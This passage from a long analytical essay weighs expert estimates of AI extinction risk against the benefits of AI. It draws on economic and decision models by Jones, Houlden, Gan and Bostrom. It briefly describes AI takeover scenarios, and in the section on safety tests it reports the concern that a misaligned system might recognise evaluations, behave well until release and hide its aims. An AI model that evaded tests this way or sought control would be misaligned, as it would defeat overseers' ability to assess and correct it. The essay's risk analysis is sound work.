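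Other sceptics accept that AI might cause terrible harm but doubt that it could kill everyone, because some people live in very remote places and an early disaster might provoke governments to act before a worse one. This is a strong argument against treating every catastrophe as extinction. It is weaker if a superintelligence controls industry and has no need to keep the planet habitable, because living somewhere remote would then offer little protection.

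Sceptics may also know less about the arguments that AI is dangerous. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the experts least familiar with basic AI safety ideas were the least concerned. The survey can't show whether learning the arguments convinces people or whether only people who already find them plausible bother to learn them.

### Warnings from insiders

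Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" within the next decade at more than 10% after Jacob Coxon resigned from the company in September 2026 (McGreevy, 2026, *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*). Hubinger considers the risk from current models low (Maxwell, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*).

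Two months later Paul Christiano, who pioneered the training of AI on human feedback and had just joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. He opened by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He means that AI systems would pursue their own goals and people could no more stop them than an ordinary citizen could stop the US military (quoted in Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). He puts the chance of this in the next year at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). His three-year estimate is near 50%, but only if the labs fail to take proactive steps (EconoTimes, 2026, *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail*).

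The 46% that *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists for Christiano was his 2023 estimate of the chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future, by any route, within ten years of building powerful AI. At the time he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%. Neither figure is an estimate of extinction, though he thinks many people would probably die in a takeover.

These statements are expert testimony. Insiders may have seen models and training methods that outsiders haven't, and an employee who warns about an employer's product has something to lose. But people who already think AI is dangerous are more likely to become safety researchers, and a lab may benefit when its product sounds powerful. If an engineer says that a bridge may collapse, the city should inspect it, but it still needs the inspection to learn how much weight the bridge can carry.

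Christiano has at least said enough for others to test part of his view. According to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gives a one-in-three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government will exist within a year if there is no slowdown. Combined with his 10% chance of a takeover, that implies a roughly 30% chance that such a system would take over if it arrived, and others can dispute the two numbers separately.

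### Are the numbers too unreliable to use?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments shouldn't base decisions on any of these estimates of extinction risk. There are normally three reasons to trust a probability. An insurer can count similar cases (a reference class). An astronomer can use tested physics to calculate whether an asteroid will hit the Earth. A weather forecaster can show good calibration, meaning that it rains on about 70% of the days when she forecasts a 70% chance of rain. Extinction from AI has no reference class and no tested theory, and nobody has a record of predicting such events. Counting the deaths AI has caused so far would probably give a very low figure, as titotal notes in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, but that figure would describe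 today's systems rather than the future ones people fear.

Waiting to see who is right doesn't solve the calibration problem, because a year without disaster is only weak evidence that the risk is low, and extinction would leave nobody to record it. Suppose you are evenly torn between a pessimist who puts the risk at 10% a year and an optimist who puts it at 0.1%. After one year without disaster, the pessimist would still have a 47% chance of being right. After ten, the chance would be 26%.

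Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody should treat 5% as a measurement. But policy decisions already depend on guesses about the future, as AI Impacts argues, and a government that refuses to write down its guess is still making one. Letting development proceed because the estimates are poor means acting as if the risk is small enough to accept, while ordering a halt means acting as if it is large. Some policies, such as better security at the labs, make sense at almost any level of risk. The case for a long delay depends on how large the risk is, because if it is tiny, millions of people could die waiting for cures for no benefit.

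*Red teaming existential risk from AI* proposes dismissing low-confidence long-range forecasts and concentrating on the harms AI already causes. Those harms deserve attention, but low confidence in a forecast of danger isn't evidence that AI is safe.

Decision theorists have other rules for cases where nobody trusts the probabilities. One is to choose a policy that does tolerably well across the whole range of estimates. Another is to choose the policy with the least bad worst case. This rule favours a pause, since extinction is worse than any delay, but it would also forbid any technology that could conceivably cause extinction. A third is to put off an irreversible step while useful information is on its way. This rule is attractive here, but waiting harms patients who need cures, so somebody has to be doing research that is likely to produce the information.

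Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, proposes also asking experts how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. If C is the strength of the evidence for and N the strength of the evidence against, the remainder, 1 − C − N, is ignorance, and the implied probability is C/(C + N). A sceptic with C = 0.0005 and N = 0.4995 gets 0.1%. A worried expert with the same C but N = 0.0015 gets 25%. They see equally strong evidence for catastrophe, and their estimates differ only because the sceptic sees good reasons to expect safety and the worried expert sees almost none.

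This helps locate a disagreement but doesn't produce a reliable total. Lohn gives the example of two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If they are undecided about the remainder, their combined belief in catastrophe is 32%. If they assign the remainder to no catastrophe, it is 3% or 4%, depending on the formula used to combine their beliefs.

### What a decision-maker can use

The estimates below cover different outcomes and periods, so averaging them would make little sense.

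| Who gave the estimate | Outcome | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Human extinction | By 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI specialists, 2022 | Human extinction | By 2100 | About 3% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | Within 100 years | Median 5%, average 14% |
| Expert panel, 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people | By 2100 | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
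| Hubinger, 2026 | AI kills everyone | Within a decade | More than 10% |
| Christiano, 2026 | AI takeover | Within three years | Near 50% if labs don't act |

A reasonable working range for the risk of extinction this century is from about 0.4% to somewhat over 10%, though some serious people give lower or higher estimates. Whether that range is precise enough depends on the decision. If we count only people alive now and ignore how many years each has left, a one-year delay that causes six million deaths must lower the chance of extinction by about 0.07 percentage points to prevent as many expected deaths as it causes. That is less than a hundredth of a total risk of 10%, but almost a fifth of a total risk of 0.38%. If LeCun is right, the total risk is too low for any delay to be worth it.

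So the most useful number is how much a delay would reduce the risk, and none of these surveys covered it. The expert panel's slow and rapid scenarios come closest, but they may differ in many ways besides what a pause would change. Forecasters could estimate the risk with and without an extra year of safety research and explain the difference. Their estimates would still be guesses, but they would bear directly on whether to delay.

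Several observations would also narrow the range. The risk would look higher if evaluators found that AI systems could copy themselves and resist being shut down, and lower if methods that control today's models kept working on much more capable ones. A smaller disaster would show whether governments respond to warnings, as the sceptics hope. If governments did little, that would remove one of the best reasons for optimism. The median expert on the 2026 panel gives a 62% chance that AI will cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050.

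The next questions from the 2022 tournament will be resolved in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters put the chance at 1% and the specialists at 9%. If Christiano is right about the next three years, those answers may come too late to help.

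## How much extinction risk would an economic planner accept for growth and longer lives?

Even if nobody can measure the extinction risk from advanced AI, we can ask how high it would have to be to outweigh the benefits. Economists approach such questions by imagining a planner who chooses on everyone's behalf. The clearest example is *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) by Charles Jones, a Stanford economist who studies growth. Jones wanted to learn what the answer depends on, not to settle it. *American Economic Review: Insights* published his model in 2024 as *The AI Dilemma*.

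### The stopping rule

In the simplest version, the planner decides how many years to run a powerful AI. While it runs, everyone's income grows at a rate g, and the AI has a constant chance δ of killing everyone each year. If the planner switches it off after T years, income will have risen from c₀ to c₀e^(gT), and the probability that humanity has survived is e^(−δT). To keep the mathematics simple, Jones assumes that all the growth and risk arrive at once and that the survivors keep the higher income for ever.

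To compare income with survival, the planner needs a price for a year of life. American policymakers typically value preventing one death at about $10 million. For a 40-year-old with 40 years left, that is $250,000 a year. The average American consumes about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years' income. Jones calls this ratio v(c) and defines it as

v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c)

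where u(c) is utility, the wellbeing a person gets from a year at income c, with death counted as zero. The term u′(c) is the extra utility from one more dollar. Dividing by it turns wellbeing into dollars, and dividing by c turns dollars into years of income.

Running the AI a little longer raises income in every future year by g, but it also brings a chance δ of losing all those years. Each lost year costs v(c) times its income. The planner therefore continues while δ × v(c) is less than g, and stops when

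v(c) = g/δ

The size of the population and the weight given to later years both drop out, because they scale the gain and the loss equally.

Suppose the AI makes income grow by 10% a year, against the usual 2% in the United States, and carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction. Then g/δ is 10, and the planner runs the AI until a year of life is worth ten years' income, up from six today. Income eventually reaches that point because a richer person gains less from another dollar and has more to lose by dying. How soon depends on how quickly the value of extra income falls as people get richer.

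Economists often assume logarithmic utility, in which every doubling of income adds the same amount of wellbeing. If today's income is 1, Jones's figures give v(c) = 6 + ln c. This reaches 10 when ln c is 4, which means income has risen about 55-fold. That takes 40 years at 10% growth. The chance of extinction over those 40 years is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33%, and this planner would accept it in return for the higher income.

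But if the yearly risk is 2%, g/δ is only 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so the same planner never switches the AI on. Jones says both risk figures are "completely made up", and experts' estimates differ by far more than a factor of two.

The answer also changes greatly if extra income loses its value faster. Economists measure this with γ, which is 1 in the logarithmic case. When γ is 2, utility in Jones's model is 7 − 1/c, which is 6 today and can never reach 7, however rich people become. The value of a year of life is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when income has risen by only 57%.

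| How fast extra income loses value | Highest possible utility (today = 6) | Years of use | Income at the end (today = 1) | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 (logarithmic) | No limit | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| γ = 2 | 7 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| γ = 3 | 6.5 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

The blogger harsimony (2024), in *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, puts the measured value of γ at about 1.5. The same rule would then give about eight years of use and a total risk of 8%.

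### Why cures change the answer

In Jones's second model, AI can lengthen lives as well as raise incomes. The planner now chooses between never using AI and using it permanently, with a one-time extinction risk of δ at the start. If U₀ is the total value of the future without AI and U₁ is its value with AI, using AI is worth the risk when (1 − δ)U₁ exceeds U₀. The highest acceptable risk is therefore 1 − U₀/U₁.

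Without AI, income grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With AI, income grows by 10% a year or becomes infinite at once, and the death rate either stays the same or halves. The table gives the highest risk the planner would accept.

| γ | 10% growth, same death rate | 10% growth, half the death rate | Infinite income, same death rate | Infinite income, half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
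| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite income justifies little extinction risk, because people in rich countries already have most of the wellbeing that money can buy. Longer lives don't lose their value this way. Jones says mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units", because a person can die of cancer or in an AI catastrophe, and the planner cares only about the total chance of dying.

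The high figures come mostly from the lower death rate. The planner gives each future year 1% less weight than the one before, and each person has a 1% chance of dying each year, so the value of the future shrinks by 2% a year. A steady stream of good years is then worth 1/0.02, or 50 years. If the death rate halves, it is worth 1/0.015, or about 67 years, and a 25% chance of extinction brings that back down to 50. Extra growth adds only a few percentage points to the acceptable risk. If AI halved the death rate but left growth at 2%, the planner with γ = 2 would accept a risk of 26%.

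The result depends heavily on how many deaths AI would prevent. In the model, AI halves the death rate on the day it is switched on, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The middle estimate in the earlier calculation of the harm from delay was that cures would prevent about 11 million of the world's 62 million yearly deaths, or 18%. With that reduction and 10% growth, Jones's formula gives a highest acceptable risk of about 14% when γ is 2 and 11% when γ is 3. Slow clinical trials matter less. If they delayed the halving of the death rate by eight years, the planner with γ = 2 would accept a 26% risk instead of 29%.

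Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a more cautious conclusion. They compare a future in which AI serves human interests with several in which it takes over and humanity dies out, either immediately or later. With realistic risk aversion, their planner would often prefer not to build such AI if the risk can't be brought to zero. This changes only if utility has no upper limit. Jones's results are similar when AI brings no cures, but if cures halve mortality, a large extinction risk is justified even when utility has a limit.

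The figures also depend on how the planner counts people who don't exist yet. Suppose the planner gives much more weight to the distant future and AI brings infinite income. With γ = 2 and no cures, the highest acceptable risk falls from 7% to 3%, since there is more future to lose. With the death rate halved, it rises from 30% to 91%. Jones keeps the birth rate fixed, so lower mortality makes the population grow faster for ever, and the planner counts every additional person as a gain. When he instead fixes the number of births each year, doubling everyone's lifespan justifies a risk of at most 50%. harsimony tried other ways of valuing population size and got answers from 8% to 52%. (Nick Bostrom's model of when to build superintelligence starts instead from the interests of people alive today.)

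Jones's planner also considers a 10% chance that everyone dies and the certain death of 10% of people equally bad. Many people think the first is far worse, and Jones accepts that a planner who agreed with them might tolerate less risk.

### If waiting or spending can lower the risk

Jones's cutoffs compare using the AI now with never using it. Using it now can be better than never using it but worse than waiting a year, and Jones notes that delay may be the best choice while the risk can still be lowered.

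For a planner with γ = 2 who faces a 10% risk and expects AI to halve the death rate, the gamble is easily worth taking, since the cutoff is 29%. But a rough calculation with Jones's figures suggests that waiting a year would be better still if it brought the risk below about 9.5%. The break-even reduction in the earlier comparison of deaths was smaller, at 0.07 percentage points, because cures were assumed to save far fewer people each year. Anyone who cites Jones's 29% as a reason to hurry therefore has to show that a year of safety work would reduce the risk very little.

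Tom Houlden's 2024 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also called *The AI Dilemma*, first drops the assumption that income stops growing when the AI is off. If income grows at an ordinary 2% a year without the AI, an almost logarithmic planner facing a 1% yearly risk runs it for 15 years instead of 37. Planners with γ of 2 or 3 no longer run it at all. The simple model had exaggerated the case for AI by making it the only source of growth.

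Houlden then tested a six-month pause that lowers the yearly extinction risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%, assuming AI would bring 30% growth. The pause helped only if extra income kept much of its value and either the planner cared a lot about the distant future or the pause achieved the larger reduction. In the best case, it raised the value of the future by 3.27%. Otherwise, it lowered that value by about 0.4%. A planner for whom extra income soon loses its value runs the AI only briefly, so a pause would remove less risk.

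Houlden also let the planner choose the length of the pause, with the risk falling by 10% or 20% for each year of waiting. In his original table, the best choice was often not to pause. In August 2025 he added a correction explaining that his code had found choices that were better than similar ones but not the best overall. With the corrected code, pausing is best in more cases, so the original table understates the case for waiting. He also warns that a pause is unlikely to make AI safer unless people invest in safety research during it.

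In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones considers how much they should invest. He starts with Covid-19, which killed about 0.3% of the people it infected and led Americans to give up nearly 4% of a year's national income through reduced economic activity. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual US national income per person.

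Whether to spend that much depends on how far the spending reduces the risk. In his main example, a one-time extinction risk of 1% arrives after ten years, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a full year's national income would remove half of that removable risk. The best choice is then to spend 15.8% of national income every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. This planner values only people alive now. If the planner also values future people equal in number to the present population, the best share rises to 29.5%.

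Since nobody knows the right inputs, Jones ran 10 million simulations with different values, including risks between 0 and 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of national income, and it was at least 1% in 65% of the runs. But in a third of the runs the planner should spend nothing, because the risk was too small or the spending too ineffective. With the other inputs from his main example, spending is not worthwhile if the risk over the decade is below about 0.25%. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% covers the whole period to 2100, so their risk for the decade would probably be below that threshold, while most of the AI specialists' estimates described earlier would not be.

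His case for spending doesn't depend on concern for distant generations. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, similarly conclude that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more government spending on preventing catastrophes. Someone who wants AI as soon as possible can also accept this, since spending on safety need not delay cures. The weak point is that nobody has measured how much a billion dollars of research reduces extinction risk.

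### If nobody knows the numbers

For a single gamble that can't be postponed, a planner who is uncertain about the risk can use the average of the possible values, weighted by how likely each is. If a 1% risk and a 49% risk are equally likely, the planner should act as if the risk were 25%. The mean of the estimates therefore matters more than the median. In the survey of AI researchers, the median answer of 5% is below the 14% cutoff calculated above, but the means of 14% to 19%, which also cover permanent disempowerment, reach or exceed it.

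The growth rate is uncertain as well. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) argues that growth is limited by the tasks AI can't yet do. AI may calculate very fast while people still have to choose which hypothesis to test, so the large gains won't come until AI can do nearly everything. The dangers may come sooner, since a system that is superhuman only at software could help someone hack a bank or a virology laboratory. This timing weakens the argument from wealth more than the argument from cures, which hardly depended on 10% growth.

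When the planner can wait, the crucial unknown is how quickly safety research works. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, studies a regulator who promises to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe near 1% and to delay no advance by more than a year. Catastrophe here is an irreversible loss of control over AI, which need not mean extinction. In Gan's example, which uses the judgements of a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, no policy can keep both promises unless safety research is at least 57% as productive as the group's figures imply.

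Gan also describes a policy in which a lab first devotes all its computing power to safety, then repeats the development it would have done at full speed. Because its computing power quadruples each year, a lab that starts a year late needs only an eighth of that power to follow the original schedule, instead of half, and can put the rest into safety. In one version, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed, and customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. These results come from an invented scenario, but they show that the value of a delay depends heavily on how the lab uses it.

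A planner who accepts a 29% risk for one generation of AI might face a similar choice with the next. After three such gambles, humanity would have a 36% chance of surviving. harsimony points out that applying Jones's rule repeatedly can lead to near-certain ruin, so a planner who expects more gambles should limit the total risk across all of them.

### If there is no planner

People would disagree about the gamble even if they agreed on the odds. With γ = 2, someone on half the average American income values a year of life at 2.5 years' income and would start the AI at any yearly risk below 4%. Someone on twice the average values it at 13 years' income and would refuse any yearly risk above about 0.8%. In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from his Stanford institute, SIEPR, Jones notes that people in poor countries may be more willing to gamble than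 people in rich ones. He also worries that the entrepreneurs who build AI may tolerate more risk than the average person. A planner can average these preferences, but must choose how much weight to give each person's life and income.

Competition may lead companies to take a gamble that every one of them thinks is bad. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, but a catastrophe would harm everyone. As more firms enter, each puts a larger share of its resources into speed. Once there are enough firms, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do more harm than good. Dziuda explains in an article from UChicago Harris (2026) that a firm dropping out would still suffer any catastrophe its rivals caused, so it may as well try to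 win.

We can still use a planner's cutoff to judge whether the outcome of such a race is acceptable, but not to predict when the firms will stop. If the acceptable risk is 14% and the race produces 20%, no single firm can bring the risk down to 14% by stopping. In the race model, however, a firm that can credibly commit to moving slowly leads its rivals to slow down too, and all of them can end up better off.

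In a 2025 lecture, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Jones suggests that governments could tax AI chips and spend the money on safety. That would address the problem that labs don't count the risks they impose on everyone else. But in the race model, giving labs more resources makes AI safer when there are few of them and more dangerous when there are many. A chip tax could therefore make AI more dangerous in a market with only a few labs, unless the revenue bought more safety than the labs would have paid for themselves.

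## When would people alive today want superintelligence to arrive?

Jones's planner adds up everyone's wellbeing, including that of people not yet born. Philosophers disagree about whether to include them. On an impersonal view, people who might live in the future matter too, even if our choice decides whether they exist, so extinction would be terrible largely because it would prevent so many future lives. On a person-affecting view, we should judge a choice by its effects on people who already exist. Extinction would still be terrible because it would kill about eight billion people, but the future lives it prevented would not make it worse.

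Nick Bostrom became known for arguing from the impersonal view. In 2003 he showed that even a very long delay in technology could be worthwhile if it made extinction less likely. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he instead takes the person-affecting view and asks when superintelligence should arrive if only people alive today count.

### A dangerous operation

Bostrom prefers to compare building superintelligence to surgery for a patient with severe heart disease, rather than to Russian roulette, as some critics do. The operation might kill the patient, but the disease will kill him fairly soon anyway, and success would bring many healthy years. Russian roulette is different because a person can stay safe by declining to play, whereas everyone alive today is going to die of something if nothing changes.

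The average person has about 40 years left. Bostrom supposes that superintelligence would produce medicine that stops ageing and gives everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. People would then live another 1,400 years on average. If launching superintelligence now has probability x of killing everyone, a person can expect (1 − x) × 1,400 more years. That is more than the original 40 years whenever x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

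The highest risk worth taking is much lower if superintelligence does less for medicine. If it raises remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the limit is 1 − 40/60, or 33%. If it prevents 18% of deaths, the middle estimate in the earlier calculation of the harm from delay, people would have about 49 years left and the limit would be 18%, close to the 14% from Jones's formula for the same reduction in deaths. So Bostrom's limit is much higher mainly because he assumes an end to ageing. He calls the 1,400 years conservative, since superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infections, but nobody has shown that medicine can stop ageing.

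### How long to wait

In Bostrom's next model, safety research lowers the risk P that a launch would kill everyone, but people go on dying of ordinary causes in the meantime. Each person's yearly chance of dying is m₀ = 1/40, or 2.5%, before the launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful one. P shrinks at a rate r. If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk every year, r is −ln(0.9), or 0.105.

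Suppose a person considers waiting slightly longer. For each year of waiting, she gains the year itself. She also gains from the fall in risk, rP, which is worth rP/m₁ years because a successful launch brings 1/m₁ years of life. But she has a chance m₀ of dying first, and would then lose the (1 − P)/m₁ years that she could have expected from a launch. Waiting stops being worthwhile when the gains equal the loss:

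1 + rP/m₁ = m₀(1 − P)/m₁

Multiplying both sides by m₁ and solving for P gives the stopping rule:

P = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

With these numbers, P is 0.0243/0.130, or 19%. People should therefore wait until the risk has fallen to 19%, or launch at once if it is already lower. A risk that starts at 50% takes 9.4 years to fall that far, and about a fifth of the people alive today would die in the meantime. Even so, waiting would raise the average person's chance of living to see a successful launch from 50% to 64%, and their expected remaining life from 700 years to about 910.

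The table shows the best wait for different starting risks and rates of safety progress.

| Remaining risk removed each year | Launch when the risk reaches | Wait if it starts at 5% | Wait if it starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | None | None | None | None |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
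| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

An early launch makes sense when safety research progresses either very slowly or very quickly. If research removes only 1% of the risk each year, waiting a year loses more lives to ordinary causes than the added safety can be expected to save, unless the risk is enormous. If it removes 90% a year, nearly all the risk is gone within two years, so there is little reason to wait longer. The longest waits make sense at rates in between, when each year still helps but it takes many years to make the risk small.

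These short waits also depend on AI ending ageing. When Bostrom posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, one reader complained that the figure of 1,400 years was arbitrary, and Bostrom agreed that he had picked it somewhat arbitrarily to illustrate the point. A larger figure would change little. If people could expect a million years of life, the best wait for a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year would shrink from eight months to five. But if they could expect only 60 years, it would grow to almost 11 years. So if advanced AI cured many diseases but did not stop ageing, the same formula would support a pause of about a decade.

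The end of ageing also explains why a delay has to reduce the risk by much more in Bostrom's model than in the earlier comparisons. In his model, 2.5% of people die during a year's wait, and nearly all of them lose centuries of life. When the risk is 10%, the wait is worthwhile only if it brings the risk below about 7.8%. The break-even point was 9.5% with Jones's figures and 9.93% in the simple count of deaths.

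### What changes the answer

Bostrom then adds several things that people care about. The table shows the effect of adding them one at a time when research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. The second column, calculated from his formulas, gives the highest risk worth taking if the only alternative were never to launch.

| Assumptions | Highest risk, now or never | Wait if the risk starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% |
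|---|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | 97% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Later years count for less (3% a year) | 44% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Life after the launch is also twice as good | 72% | None | 6.7 years |
| People also dislike gambling with their lives | 61% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Discounting makes the largest difference. At 3% a year, a year of life in 2050 counts for about half as much as one now. The 1,400 years after a successful launch are then worth about 33 years of life now, and the 40 years without one are worth 18. A person who discounts at this rate has much less reason to risk the years she already expects.

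If superintelligence would make life much better as well as longer, people have a reason to launch it sooner. This reason has limits, because the better life would be, the more people would lose if the launch went wrong. With the same discounting and rate of safety progress, waiting is still best at any risk above 34%, however good life would be afterwards.

People who are averse to gambling with their lives would want to wait longer for superintelligence. Few people would toss a coin for double their remaining years or immediate death. Bostrom uses a typical degree of aversion from studies of health choices, at which a person would want about a 60% chance of success before taking that bet. Those studies asked about ordinary lifespans, so applying their results to lifespans of centuries is questionable.

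Medical progress without superintelligence would also give people more reason to wait. Bostrom thinks that if people knew ageing would slow by 90% within five years anyway, it might make sense to launch superintelligence 50 years from now, once the risk was tiny. This strengthens the case for specialised medical AI, since each cure it finds gives people more time to wait for a safer launch. Another reader objected that Bostrom never estimates how likely such progress is, although he admits that it could change his answer considerably. But if less powerful AI made the world more dangerous, for example by spreading biological weapons, people would have less time to wait.

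### Hurry, then pause

In the models so far, safety research proceeds at a steady pace. Bostrom expects it to speed up once AGI exists, because researchers could then test the actual system and use it to help them. In one scenario, AGI is five years away, and research removes 5% of the risk each year until then. After AGI arrives, research removes risk at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for five years and 2% a year after that. Pausing for the first 1.3 years would remove almost half of the remaining risk, and pausing for another five years would remove less than a quarter of what was left.

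If people could choose both when AGI arrives and how long to hold it back, they would often do best to follow what Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This means building AGI as fast as possible, then pausing briefly to make it safe before deploying it widely.

The pause matters far more than hurrying. The table uses Bostrom's figures to show the chance that a person alive today lives to see a successful launch, assuming the risk starts at 50% in the five-year scenario.

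| Plan | Chance of living to see a successful launch |
|---|---|
| Build AGI now, then pause for 1.3 years | 72% |
| Build AGI in five years, then pause for 1.3 years | 68% |
| Build AGI now and launch at once | 50% |

Hurrying adds about three percentage points, and skipping the pause afterwards subtracts more than twenty. So anyone who uses Bostrom's slogan to argue for speed has to explain why the labs would stop at the right moment. In the race model discussed earlier, competition pushed firms to go faster even when they expected a bad result. Bostrom says any lab's current lead is only a few months, and warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

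His last model adds safety tests. Nobody knows how dangerous the new system is, but its risk is one of seven levels from 1% to 99%. Researchers run a test each time their work has lowered the risk by another fifth, and the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. A system with a 95% risk therefore fails almost every time. Systems with risks of 10% and 20% pass 90% and 80% of the time, so the test results do little to distinguish them.

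With tests, the best plan is to launch early if the system keeps passing and to keep working on it if it fails. In one scenario, this delays the average launch from 3.9 years after AGI arrives to about 5 and lowers the risk from 23% to 21%. In another, it brings the launch forward by two years and slightly raises the risk. The tests help in both cases, but the model assumes that a system can't recognise a test and behave well until it is released. In *Full speed ahead!*, his criticism of Bostrom and Amodei, the mathematician Olle Häggström points to growing evidence that current AI systems are beginning to understand their situation. He thinks a misaligned superintelligence might hide its intelligence and its aims.

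### The old, the sick and the poor

Few people have the average 40 years left to live. The same formula gives very different results for people with more or less time left, again assuming that research removes a tenth of the risk each year.

| Average years left | Launch when the risk reaches | Wait if it starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | None | None |
| 10 | 48% | None | 4 months |
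| 40 | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 60 | 13% | 4 years | 12.7 years |

If the risk of extinction from superintelligence starts at 50%, a healthy woman of 25 would want to wait more than twelve years before launching it, while her grandmother would want to launch it almost at once. Both preferences are reasonable, because the grandmother is much less likely to live through a long wait.

The figures for the very ill assume that the new medicine is available from the day of launch. Bostrom accepts that clinical trials would slow the medical benefits of AI just short of AGI, but his model has no such delay for superintelligence. If cures took eight years to reach patients, the average person's threshold would stay at about 19%. But someone certain to die within a year would gain nothing from an immediate launch, and so would have no reason to accept any risk. People with ten years left would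 have a better reason to hurry, because they could expect to live to see the cures.

Like Jones, Bostrom thinks poor people have more reason to gamble, so they may prefer an earlier date. He thinks people in poor countries have fewer years left than people in rich countries, even though they are younger on average. He adds that many theories of justice give extra weight to the worst off. On such a theory, society should launch earlier than the average person would choose.

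That conclusion depends on poor people receiving the benefits. A reader asked what would happen if only about 3,000 billionaires got the longer lives. The world's average remaining life expectancy would rise by only a few hours. If half of humanity got the treatments, the average would rise to 720 years and the limit on risk would still be 94%, but the other half would bear that risk without benefiting. A higher average can't justify the risk to them. Many people can still lack a cure years after it goes on sale, as happened with hepatitis C.

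Someone might also think that a person who reaches 70 has had a full life, so living for centuries more would add little. This would favour a later launch, because the young would have the most to lose and the old would have little to gain. Bostrom replies that extra years seem less attractive today because old age brings illness and loneliness, which the new medicine might prevent. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people want to go on living, but weaker evidence that they would risk everyone else's life to do so.

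### Counting people who don't exist yet

Future people have the opposite interest from people who are dying now. They lose very little if superintelligence arrives in 2060 instead of 2030, but they would never be born if it caused human extinction first.

Suppose the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year. The best wait for people alive today would then be eight months. Suppose also that, if humanity survives, ten more people will live for every person alive today. That is about 80 billion people, or roughly six centuries of births at today's rate. If each of them would gain as much from a successful launch as someone alive now, and waiting doesn't reduce their number, the best wait rises to about 28 years. By then the risk would be about 1%, and half of the people alive today would have died. With one future person for each living one, the best wait would be seven years.

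People who only partly accept the impersonal view can still want a longer wait. A reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* calculated that, in the same case, people who gave up a tenth of their expected remaining years for the sake of future generations would wait 11 years instead of eight months. They could still expect about 1,008 more years of life. By Bostrom's formula, the risk would have fallen to about 6%.

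In his reply to critics, Bostrom described the person-affecting view as one component of a more plausible view, or one party in a "moral parliament" where several theories have a vote. He doesn't claim that it is correct. He also argued that governments act more as if they cared about their present citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live. They spend much more on services for today's voters than on preventing climate change.

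One critic replied that if everyone became infertile but otherwise lived happily until they died, almost any politician would call it a catastrophe, although nobody alive would die sooner. This is a strong argument against ignoring future people altogether. But it doesn't show that 80 billion possible people should outweigh eight billion actual ones, an idea many people find just as hard to accept. A defender of Bostrom's approach cited a survey in which people did not rate human extinction as uniquely bad when asked plainly.

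In *How to neglect the long term*, the philosopher Hayden Wilkinson argues that anyone who rejects concern for the distant future on moral grounds alone has to accept severe theoretical drawbacks. He thinks critics would do better to dispute the facts, for example by denying that we have promising ways to help people in the far future. In the case of superintelligence, that would mean denying that a delay would make extinction much less likely.

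### What people want, and whether they agreed

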